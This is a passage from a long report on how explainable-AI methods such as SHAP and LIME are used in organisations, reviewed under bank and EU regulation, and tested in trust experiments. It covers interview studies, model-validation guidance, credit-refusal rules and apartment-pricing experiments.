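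Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depend on Anthropic's own testing systems or on settings that the public can't use. It adds that this is common among the leading companies, and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google about some aspects of its testing. Internal analysis is even harder to repeat, because it requires the activations of a model whose weights the company keeps private. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code, along with trained versions of the tool for open models, so other researchers can test the method, as the experiment with implausible descriptions did. But they have to rely on Anthropic's account of what it found in Claude.

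## Interviews and surveys on how organisations use explanations

Anthropic publishes some of its internal checks, but banks and insurers rarely do, so researchers mostly have to ask employees how these firms use explanations. In studies from 2018 to 2026, employees mainly used attributions to debug their own models and to persuade colleagues. The people affected by a model's decisions seldom saw an explanation.

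### Who sees the explanations

In the broadest of these studies, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. They hoped the tools would help them find out why a model did badly on certain inputs, notice when new data drifted from the training data, answer customers' complaints and get models through internal audits.

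The other 30 or so came from about 20 organisations. Most of these belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit where several of the researchers worked, so the sample probably leans towards organisations that already cared about the subject. Attribution was by far the most common method, usually with Shapley values. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples of explanations in use, six of them attributions. The audience was machine-learning engineers in five examples, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators in the other three. None of the explanations were for borrowers, policyholders or people whose posts a moderator had removed.

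Some organisations had tried to explain a model's decisions to the people affected. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced the price of their policy, but the calculation was too slow and mostly returned a few very unusual drivers who influenced everybody's price. Other interviewees worried that explanations could leak private data. Many organisations had no clear idea what an explanation was for. One researcher said that executives promoted explainability, but sometimes only as a box to tick.

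Another obstacle was that explanations often contradicted domain experts, whose judgement the organisations generally treated as correct. Bhatt and colleagues partly blamed spurious correlations that the models had learned. If so, the explanation may accurately show a fault in the model, and keeping it from customers would not fix that fault.

One company in the study did find a fault this way. It built models to analyse drivers' faces on video. As its engineers expected, the smile detector relied on the mouth. But a second model, meant to detect raised cheeks, also relied on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers could see this in heatmaps for a handful of videos but had no way to review them for 100 million frames. For drowsiness, they trained a separate network for each cue, such as closed eyes or yawning, and combined the outputs with a simple model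 so that they could see which cues mattered.

The non-profit Partnership on AI concludes in its own summary, *Explainable AI in Practice Falls Short of Transparency Goals*, that the methods in use were not yet good enough to make organisations accountable to outsiders.

### Builders, breakers and consumers

People with different jobs in a company also use explanations to reach agreement. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and sorted the people involved with a model into three roles. Builders design and test it. Breakers, such as doctors, product managers and auditors, know the subject or the law and look for problems, but often know little about machine learning. Consumers, such as a bank's loan staff, use the predictions. One person can have several roles.

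In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors start negotiating before there is a model, by writing a "model white paper" that explains every feature and why using it would not break the law. A data engineer at a large bank said that designing the features with the compliance team made it easier to win its trust later.

Consumers of explanations also negotiate what they are shown. A data scientist in healthcare told Hong and colleagues that a list of the ten highest-scoring features was no use to doctors. The doctors named five things they always look at and wanted to see those with the prediction. This makes the display easier to act on, but it no longer shows what the model relies on, so the doctors would not find out if the prediction depended mainly on another feature.

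Another team's users expected that a higher grade average or admission-test score would never count against an applicant. The team built this rule into the model as a constraint, which guaranteed it for every applicant. Attributions could only have suggested that the rule held for the applicants someone had checked.

Explanations also build trust between colleagues. A data scientist in banking described giving plots to the internal audit, legal and compliance teams so that they could "carry that up the chain". As they came to trust him, they gave his team more freedom in its choice of models and asked for less monitoring. That is reasonable if the plots were good evidence, but trust in a person can then replace checks on the next model. A design manager at a software company had a similar worry that when enough colleagues say a system can be trusted, others build on it until there are "layered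 assumptions on top of assumptions".

*How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Data scientists used SHAP and LIME with technical and legal colleagues but had no standard method for end users. Ten of the 14 found it hard to explain models to non-technical people, and seven complained that there was no standard approach.

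Nine also saw a conflict with security or privacy. One of them had worked on detecting car-insurance fraud, where a detailed explanation of why the system flagged a claim would help fraudsters avoid detection. Seven said that explainability reduces accuracy. Habiba and colleagues recorded this belief but did not test it, and it is often wrong on tabular data. The readable pneumonia model, for example, was slightly more accurate than the random forest. A team that assumes explainability will reduce accuracy may choose a black box it does not need.

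### From the notebook to the meeting

Interviewees usually describe only their own part of a project. For *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018), Passi spent six months of 2017 working as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company, so Passi and Jackson could follow a result through to the people who would use it. One of the company's subsidiaries wanted to know which customers were about to cancel their subscriptions.

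The data science team had two models. About 30% of the customers that the better one marked as likely to cancel did so. A business analyst at the subsidiary had expected 80% or 90%. The team had been labelling each customer "likely" or "not likely" to cancel, but it switched to a list ranked by probability. The director of data science said openly that this would play down the 30%. The change was not necessarily misleading, because if 5% of all customers cancel, phoning people from a list on which 30% cancel is six times as efficient as phoning at random. But the analysts needed both percentages to work that out.

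The team then showed two of the subsidiary's analysts its results and a list of the most important features. Within minutes, both called the results useful. Passi and Jackson report that the analysts based this judgement entirely on the feature list. In an hour, performance figures came up once, and nobody looked at a single customer's account. The director asked whether the results matched the analysts' gut feeling, and one replied, "Definitely! These are things we already focus on".

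The other analyst did object, asking why a feature that the subsidiary considered important was not in the top ten. The project manager suggested that the subsidiary might already be handling it so well that it no longer affected who left. That may have been true, but if expected features count in a model's favour and missing ones do not count against it, no list of top features could make the analysts doubt the model. One of the team's models used two years of monthly data. If those data included the feature, the team could have tested the suggestion by checking whether the feature's importance had fallen over that time.

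A feature list already leaves out a lot, and other organisations simplify further. One company in the study by Bhatt and colleagues explains credit models for lenders. It preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's explanations did not match human intuition. Some of Krishna's participants gave the same reason, but it is a poor one. A better reason is that LIME's results changed with the random seed, as an interviewee of Hong and colleagues found.

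The company then turns the scores into percentages, so that a lender's support staff could tell a customer that "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Suppose the scores are +0.11 for age, −0.05 for income and +0.04 for debt. Their absolute values add up to 0.20, so age gets 55%, income 25% and debt 20%. Another applicant with scores of +0.011, −0.005 and +0.004 would get the same percentages, even though the first applicant's prediction is 0.10 above the baseline and the second's is only 0.01 above it. The percentages also leave out the baseline itself.

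A result can lose even more detail when someone puts it into words. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed someone whose team had built a credit-scoring model for a bank in Asia. People on the business side were used to regression coefficients and could not follow the team's SHAP plots, so the interviewee sorted the features by hand into those with a linear, an inverse or a complex effect.

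The business side could now discuss the model, but only in terms of the three categories. If the chart for age had a spike at 38, like the one in the census study, the label "complex" would apply but wouldn't reveal the spike. The bank's credit card base later grew by 40%, which suggests the model was good for business, but not that the categories described it correctly.

By the time of the meeting, people may see a short list or a few words, and some are more able to object than others. The lenders' risk analysts review Shapley values before launch, and auditors in banks can delay a model through formal review. The subsidiary's analysts could ask questions but depended on the builders for answers.

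Business staff also seem to have been reluctant to criticise. They hesitated to point out the data science team's mistakes to Passi, and made polite remarks such as "maybe the problem is on our side". He had to promise not to pass their criticism on to his managers. Speaking up in a meeting with the director present was probably even harder. The customers whose accounts the model scored had no say.

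### Practice in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies describe similar methods and obstacles. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty-four had used attribution, and between them they named 16 different techniques. They could give several reasons for choosing a method. Eighteen mentioned that it was easy to use or well documented, 16 that it was popular, and only 10 that it had rigorous research behind it.

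Fifteen participants had compared explanations with expert knowledge, and four had run a user study. Eight either had not checked whether the explanations reflected the model or had assumed they did. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and fifteen had trouble explaining the results to end users.

Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 finance professionals, mostly in Europe, between April and November 2025. The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions that any system must meet. Whether people could understand the system then determined whether they used it. By contrast, only three of the 34 people surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues gave compliance as a goal. This may be because the survey included researchers and was not limited to a heavily regulated field like finance. The samples differ too much to measure a trend by comparing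 these studies with those of 2020.

The clearest change is the use of language models. One finance professional uses them to turn Shapley values into readable text, and another insists that someone must constantly check such text by hand. That caution seems justified, given the experiment in which summaries of SHAP scores made corrupted forecasts look reliable to language models.

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on models for text, most of them in industry. Eight used SHAP and seven used LIME, often on classifiers, and 11 found their explanation methods insufficient. Interviewees considered large language models too large for the usual methods to be feasible, and wanted libraries that could handle generated text as well as classification. The interviews ended in September 2024, and toolkits such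 as Interpreto now support both.

Some of the finance professionals judge language models by whether their answers come from the source. When an internal assistant answers a question about company documents, they use software to compare the answer with those documents. The comparison doesn't explain why the model gave that answer, but an employee deciding whether to rely on it would probably find a supporting passage more useful than scores for every word of the question.

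*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) recommends that organisations treat explanation as teamwork, set aside time for it, and have a person pass explanations on to those affected. The interviewee who sorted features into three categories was already doing something like this for colleagues. Unlike a chart, a person in this role can answer questions, but they also decide what to leave out.

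### What interviewees can and cannot know

Interviews are good evidence about purposes, roles and obstacles, because a data scientist knows why she made a chart, whom she showed it to and what they found confusing. She may not know whether the chart was correct, and these studies did not test the interviewees' models to find out. For example, an interview can establish that risk analysts reviewed a credit model and confirmed that it uses the features a person would use, but not how many faulty models passed the same review.

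People's satisfaction with explanations cannot replace such a test. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 26 of the 34 people said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, including some who could not have known whether the explanations were accurate. The researchers note that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part, and that practitioners can be enthusiastic about tools they misread, as Kaur and colleagues observed.

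Other samples have similar gaps. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts and completed 15 interviews. Hong and colleagues spoke to 22 people, 17 of whom were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, which means much of what we know about breakers and consumers comes from builders. A builder may remember the experts approving the model at a meeting and never learn that one of them left unconvinced.

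Hong and colleagues recommend observing people at work to corroborate what they say. If Passi had only interviewed the team about the subscription model, he might have heard that the analysts had confirmed the important features. Because he was there, he could also report how little they discussed the model's performance and how the project manager answered the objection. His notes don't show whether the analysts were right to accept the model. Checking this would require comparing the model's list with the customers who later cancelled, and testing whether the features on the slide were the ones it relied on.

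## What supervisors and regulators ask developers to show

Few outsiders can make a company carry out such tests. Bank supervisors come closest, because they have long expected banks to have someone other than the developer review a model. Some rules and guidance for banks, insurers and other companies mention explanations but largely let companies choose the method. A vendor's summary of these documents may be out of date or stricter than the text.

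### Validation and effective challenge

Model validation is a review of a model, usually before its first use, by people independent of those who built it. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervise US banks, issued new guidance on it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) replaced its 2011 guidance, SR 11-7.

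The supervisors divide validation into three parts. To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and the developer's tests. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's predictions with what happened. In ongoing monitoring, they check whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change.

Good practice also involves "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who know enough to criticise the model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. The analyst who asked Passi's team about a missing feature knew the business and had not built the model, but depended on the builders for an answer. A bank's validator should be able to run the test herself and hold the model back until she is satisfied.

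Interpretability appears once in the guidance, under conceptual soundness. When validators can't evaluate the theory behind a model, the supervisors suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical, so an attribution chart is one option among several. The guidance does not name a method or explain how a validator should check that an attribution is right.

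The interagency guidance on model risk management (SR 26-2) sets no enforceable standard, so banks are free to depart from it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to supervisory criticism. Supervisors can still act if a bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or engages in unsafe practices. A bank that cannot explain its credit model has not broken a rule in SR 26-2, but may find it harder to defend itself if the model causes large losses.

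The supervisors expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller ones only if they depend heavily on complex models. They exclude generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because both are new and changing quickly. If a bank uses a language model to turn a credit model's Shapley values into sentences, the guidance covers only the credit model. The supervisors leave controls for the excluded tools to each bank's risk management.

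The change also removed older, more specific advice. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, withdrew the agency's 2021 handbook on the subject, in which it had asked banks to decide whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. It also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. In the 2026 bulletin, the OCC announced plans to ask banks and others for information about their use of AI, so more guidance may follow.

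### What a validation file might contain

The supervisors do not prescribe a form for the evidence. The table below shows how a developer could organise it for a model that predicts credit card defaults. The middle column comes from the guidance, but the model and the figures in the last column are invented.

| Part of the file | What the guidance describes | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A clear statement of purpose | Estimate the chance that an applicant defaults within a year |
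| Design | Key choices, assumptions and data | Decision trees trained on 200,000 past accounts |
| Attributions | Interpretability measures, as one option | The latest repayment status has the largest Shapley values, as the developer had predicted in writing |
| Intervention check | Not mentioned | Changing the status of late payers to "on time" lowers their average predicted risk from 30% to 12% |
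| Benchmark | Comparison with other models | A glass-box model has an AUROC of 0.77, against 0.78 for this model |
| Outcomes | Predictions compared with results | All accounts: 6% predicted, 6% actual. Late payers: 30% predicted, 24% actual |
| Limits and monitoring | Known limitations and checks during use | Not for business loans; monthly comparison of predictions with defaults |

The attributions match the developer's expectation, and the intervention check confirms that the model relies on repayment status. Neither shows whether it relies on it too much. The outcomes row does suggest a problem, because the model overestimates the risk of late payers by six percentage points. If the test data include 2,000 late payers, the standard error is

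$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{2000}} \approx 0.010$$

or about one percentage point, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With only 100 late payers it would be 4.6 points, and the gap could easily be chance. This comparison of predicted and actual default rates within a group is what the published repayment-status case lacked.

A validator could now ask the developer to correct the predictions for late payers, or to limit the effect of repayment status and retrain the model. She could also ask why the bank needs the complex model, since the glass-box model is almost as accurate. She would also need the baseline, the value function and the other settings in the 2026 reporting checklist, although no supervisor requires that checklist. The file should record her objections and what the developer did about them, because the developer's charts alone do not show that anyone challenged the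 model.

### Accepting less explainability in return for safeguards

The attributions in such a file may be wrong. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, lists the weaknesses that supervisors should know about. An explanation may not represent how the model reached its decision, may change drastically after a small change in the input, and may not hold for a wider population. No measure of an explanation's correctness is generally accepted, and a misleading explanation can look plausible.

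It is easy to test whether explanations are unstable. Suppose two applicants have the same record except that one earns 40,000 and the other 40,100, and the explanations attribute the first refusal to debt and the second to a short credit history. If the model treats the two applicants alike, at least one explanation is misleading. But if the model behaves differently above and below 40,050, the explanations should differ, and the problem may be in the model. A validator should therefore run the model on incomes between the two before blaming the explanation method.

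Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidance from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple of the documents mentioned explainability directly. The others implied it through duties such as documenting a model's logic and assessing whether its design was sound. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates had the strictest rule on models bought from vendors, which banks must not treat as fit for purpose unless they fully understand them. Neither of the US documents in the review is still in force, so the paper's account of the US position is out of date.

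They also noticed that a model nobody can explain tends to receive a high-risk rating, which brings stricter requirements, including those that depend on explaining the model. If applied strictly, the guidance would rule out many neural networks for important decisions.

One proposal would let a bank use a complex model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard, provided that it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. In return, the bank would test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, control its data more tightly and keep people involved in decisions. Automatic circuit breakers would stop the model in extreme conditions, and the bank would have to be ready to withdraw it quickly from important uses. When a bank uses a model to calculate how much capital it must hold, supervisors could restrict the model to certain types of loan or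 set a minimum for the result.

The argument for this exchange is that refusing an accurate model also does harm. A bank that predicts defaults badly lends to people who cannot repay and turns away people who can. The safeguards also work without a correct explanation, which is an advantage if explanations are unreliable.

A model can perform better because it has learned a shortcut, as the COVID-19 classifiers did on images from their original sources. A shortcut that works the same way every day will also pass a stability test. In lending, monitoring is slow because a default may come a year or more after the decision, and incomplete because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Human overseers can miss problems too. Most of the people in Kaur's survey considered a model ready to deploy whether its charts were real or scrambled. The most useful safeguard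 is probably to compare the model with simpler ones on substantially different inputs, where a shortcut is more likely to fail. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest this comparison as a way to justify choosing a complex model.

In July 2025, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors advised supervisors to require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially outcomes that affect customers or solvency. Under this advice, an insurer could restrict itself to simple models, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones. It could also deploy a complex model together with a tool such as Shapley values or LIME, as long as it recognises the tool's limits. Where the risk is high or the tool is too limited, the insurer could choose a simpler model. If it keeps a model that it can't explain well enough, it should document extra controls,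 such as human oversight.

This advice gives more weight to switching to a simpler model, while Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more concerned about losing a better-performing one. The difference may often be small in practice. On tabular data such as insurance and credit records, a glass-box model can come close to the accuracy of a complex one, so a company should measure the gap before asking for an exception.

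The insurance supervisors also want explanations to suit their audience, with technical detail for auditors and something simpler for policyholders. In one of their examples, a customer is told that the premium was "influenced primarily by your driving history (40% impact)", followed by vehicle type at 30% and location at 20%. This explanation has the same defects as the lender's percentages in the study by Bhatt and colleagues, and the customer cannot tell from it whether her driving history raised or lowered the price.

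Supervisors will need the skills to assess such explanations. A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (August 2025) described a project with the Hong Kong and UK authorities to build prototype tools for supervisors. The project offers them points of reference but sets no fixed standards, so banks remain responsible for explaining their own models.

### Tests of the tools on credit models

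The tool that produced the attributions in a file partly determines how far a validator can trust them. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford tested this on models that predict whether borrowers will default (Blattner and Spiess, 2023, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*). They built four models, from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features, using credit bureau records for a representative sample of US consumers between 2009 and 2017. Seven companies that sell diagnostic tools then analysed these models, and four of the companies also supplied their own. The researchers also ran open-source tools.

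Each tool had to identify the features behind individual refusals, differences between groups such as races, and the model's overall behaviour, including how it changed on data from a later period. The researchers assessed whether those features were related to the model's predictions, whether different tools agreed, and whether the results helped lenders do what regulation requires of them.

The main test of accuracy was an intervention check, in which the researchers improved the features a tool had identified and recorded how far the applicant's predicted risk of default fell. They repeated this with randomly chosen features and with features closely correlated with the identified ones. In an invented example, a refused applicant has a predicted risk of 30%. If improving the four features identified by the tool lowers the risk to 18%, while improving four correlated features lowers it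 to 22% and improving four random ones lowers it to 28%, the tool has found features that matter. If improving the identified features lowers the risk only to 27%, the tool has done little better than a random choice. A bank could run the same test on its own model.

Some tools passed all three tasks, while others did no better than choosing correlated or even random features. No tool was best at everything. The gap between good and bad tools was wider for complex models, which most need explaining. A validator therefore cannot assume that a chart from an untested tool describes the model better than a random list of features would.

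The accurate tools also tended to agree with each other, whereas Krishna and colleagues found disagreements. On complex models, even accurate tools often identified different features, but most of these conflicts disappeared when the researchers grouped related features. For example, one tool might identify mortgage payments 30 days late and another might identify those 60 days late, but both belong under "mortgage delinquency". The grouped result is enough for a validator who only needs to know that the model relies on missed mortgage payments. Finding out whether it relies on the 30-day or the 60-day figure would require a further test.

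When the researchers dropped the few features that companies had correctly named as the main sources of differences between groups, fairness did not improve significantly, and the models became much less accurate. Automated methods that optimised accuracy and fairness together during training produced better alternatives. Blattner and Spiess suggest that these methods did better because they considered a wider range of features and took fairness into account from the start of development.

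Blattner and Spiess acknowledge that they did not know which features mattered most, because they used real data and planted no faults. They could therefore rank the tools against each other and against random choices, but could not say how often even the best tool was wrong. The credit bureau also required them to hide the exact names of the features, so the companies could not apply their knowledge of lending. A tool that passed can show what a model relies on, but someone who knows lending still has to judge whether that reliance makes sense.

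The models were simpler and less tested than those that lenders use, so the results may not carry over exactly. Companies have also had more than three years to change their products. The funders included JPMorgan Chase, itself a large lender, and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, but a lender or vendor would be unlikely to favour the finding that some commercial tools did no better than chance. The researchers did not aim to name the best and worst products, so a bank has to test whatever tool it buys.

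### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders must also explain their decisions to the people they refuse. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. A lender cannot just tell an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The regulation does not fix the number of reasons, according to the official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

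An attribution can supply candidates for these reasons, but the choice of baseline can change which one ranks first. Suppose a scoring model deducts 2 points for each percentage point of income an applicant spends on debt and adds 4 points for each year of credit history. An applicant spends 42% of her income on debt and has two years of credit history.

| Compared with | Average debt | Average history | Points from debt | Points from history |
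|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40% | 6 years | −4 | −16 |
| Approved applicants | 30% | 7 years | −24 | −20 |

The main reason for refusing a loan applicant may be her short history if the baseline is all applicants, but her debt if the baseline is approved applicants. Both calculations are correct, but the second is probably more useful to her for seeing how she differs from people who got the loan. A lender should choose one baseline, explain the choice in the validation file, and use it for every applicant.

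The features also need translating into reasons a person can understand. Blattner and Spiess could not test this step because the feature names were hidden from the companies, so their results cover only the first half of the process.

Two CFPB circulars used to explain how the duty applied to complex models. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* summarises the first, which required a lender to give specific reasons even if it used a black-box model that it could not interpret. The second, the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), warned that ticking a reason on the agency's sample form was enough only if the reason was specific and a principal one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawals are not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

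The duty to give specific, principal reasons for a refusal comes from Regulation B, so it still applies to lenders with black-box models after the withdrawal. The agency amended the regulation on 22 April 2026, but the summary in the CFPB's *Regulations and policy* mentions no change to refusal notices. Lenders no longer have the agency's detailed explanation of what the duty requires for black-box models.

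The amendment removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discrimination because of its results, even without intent. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date. The change weakens one legal reason to look for features that cause differences between groups, which was one of the tasks in the FinRegLab tests. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the amendment in court. The other plaintiffs include SolasAI, a company whose tool was in those tests.

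Some commercial guides are out of date. Plainstamp's *CFPB Circular 2023-03 (AI credit decisions)*, a compliance guide for software builders, still called the withdrawn circular the agency's "authoritative position" in May 2026. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) attributes very similar advice to a "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026, but the CFPB's list of recent actions includes no such circular. Liput, who heads a company that sells risk-management tools to lenders, may have confused it with Circular 2022-03, which closely matches his description.

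He also advises lenders to document how they turn a model's output into the reasons they give, so that reviewers can check those reasons. This is sensible, and a validator would want to see the documentation, but the duty to give reasons does not require it. A developer who hears that a law "requires" a certain kind of chart should ask for the exact provision and check that it is still in force.

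### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets binding documentation and transparency duties for "high-risk" systems, although most of these duties do not apply yet. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness and many that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers companies outside the EU if they place systems on the EU market.

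The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Three of its articles matter most for explanations:

- **Article 11** requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation covers the system's general logic, the main design choices and assumptions, the training data, and the tests and their results.
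- **Article 13** requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe its accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output.
- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision that relies on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

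None of these articles requires SHAP, LIME or any other attribution method. A provider could use attributions to help deployers interpret a credit score, or build a glass-box model and describe it directly. A list of Shapley values alone would probably not satisfy Article 86, because it leaves out what the bank's staff did with the score. The provider's documentation could contain much the same evidence as the validation file above, but the law requires documentation here, while US supervisors only recommend it.

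The duties on providers were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The National Law Review names credit assessment, employment and education among the listed uses. A lender's model for predicting loan defaults would normally fall under the 2027 date, and a scan classifier sold as a medical device under the 2028 date.

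Article 86 has not been postponed, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until the new dates. Until then, people will probably find it hard to use the right Article 86 gives them.

If a lender puts a credit model into service before 2 December 2027, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private lender could therefore keep using an old, poorly documented model for years, while a competitor that introduces a better one has to document it in full.

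Lawmakers said the delay was partly because the technical standards were late. These standards should show providers how to meet the Act's general requirements. Until they are ready, a vendor who calls a dashboard "AI Act compliant" is giving its own interpretation of the law. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the amendment also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies. A list of duties that is correct for a large bank may therefore include more than a small lender has to do.

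## Experiments on how explanations change people's trust in a model

Laws and guidance call for companies to explain their models, but not to check whether the explanations help people judge how much to trust them. Experiments can test this if they show participants both sound and faulty models, or both correct and wrong predictions.

### Measuring warranted trust

Suppose a company asks managers whether they would deploy a model. Some managers judge a sound model and others a faulty one, and each manager gets either no explanation or one of two kinds. The table gives invented figures for the share of each group that would deploy the model they judged.

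| | Sound model | Faulty model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Explanation A | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| Explanation B | 75% | 35% | 40 points |

Explanation A raises approval of both models by 15 points, so managers are no better at telling them apart. Explanation B lowers average approval from 60% to 55% but doubles the gap. A questionnaire about trust would favour A, although only B makes trust more warranted. The quantity to measure is

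$$W = \big[P_E(\text{sound}) - P_E(\text{faulty})\big] - \big[P_0(\text{sound}) - P_0(\text{faulty})\big]$$

where $P_E$ is the approval rate with an explanation and $P_0$ the rate without one. $W$ is 0 for explanation A and 20 points for explanation B.

If each person judges one whole model, a study measuring $W$ needs about 190 people in each of four groups to reliably detect a 20-point change. Most of the experiments below have people judge single predictions instead, since one person can judge dozens.

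To measure how people rely on a model for single predictions, researchers can ask them for an answer, show them the model's advice, and ask again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four outcomes. When the advice is wrong, a person whose first answer was right can keep it (correct self-reliance) or change it (over-reliance). When the advice is right, a person whose first answer was wrong can change it (correct reliance on the model) or keep it (under-reliance). If the first answer matches the advice, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the advice.

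A single score that combines these outcomes can be misleading. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper reports an overall increase in appropriate reliance, but notes that this does not show people became better at telling good advice from bad. If 80% of the advice is correct, people who follow both correct and incorrect advice 5 percentage points more often will be right more often.

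### What questionnaires record

Many studies only ask people how much they trust a system. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, 60 of which used surveys or questionnaires. They found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The correlation does not show whether the systems deserved the trust.

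*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, which mainly used rating scales. Such a scale would also record an increase if an explanation made clinicians trust a faulty model more.

High trust may also go with less checking. In a fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more used its explanations more often (correlation 0.26) and the underlying evidence less often (−0.29). One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlations are small and don't show that trust caused the difference, but they are a reason not to take a manager's enthusiasm for a chart as a sign that she has examined the model.

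### Readable house-price models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model whose workings they can see. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw the model as a black box. On ordinary apartments every version gave the same prediction, so only the presentation could affect how people used it.

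In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the readable two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions, so a questionnaire alone would have shown an increase in trust that did not appear in their behaviour. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the people using it, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

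The researchers then tested whether people could spot a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people with the black box did. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with the readable model were no longer worse at correcting it. To test the suspicion more directly, the researchers showed a randomly chosen half of the 800 participants in the fourth experiment a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model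 more, and there was no longer a clear difference between the readable model and the black box.

Glass-box models can still be useful despite these results. The researchers had found the problem apartment by reading the model's weights, which would have been harder with a black box. A developer can do the same and tell stakeholders which cases the model gets wrong, since stakeholders may not notice. However, the participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and a validator with a week to study a model might notice much more.

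### Explanations and joint accuracy

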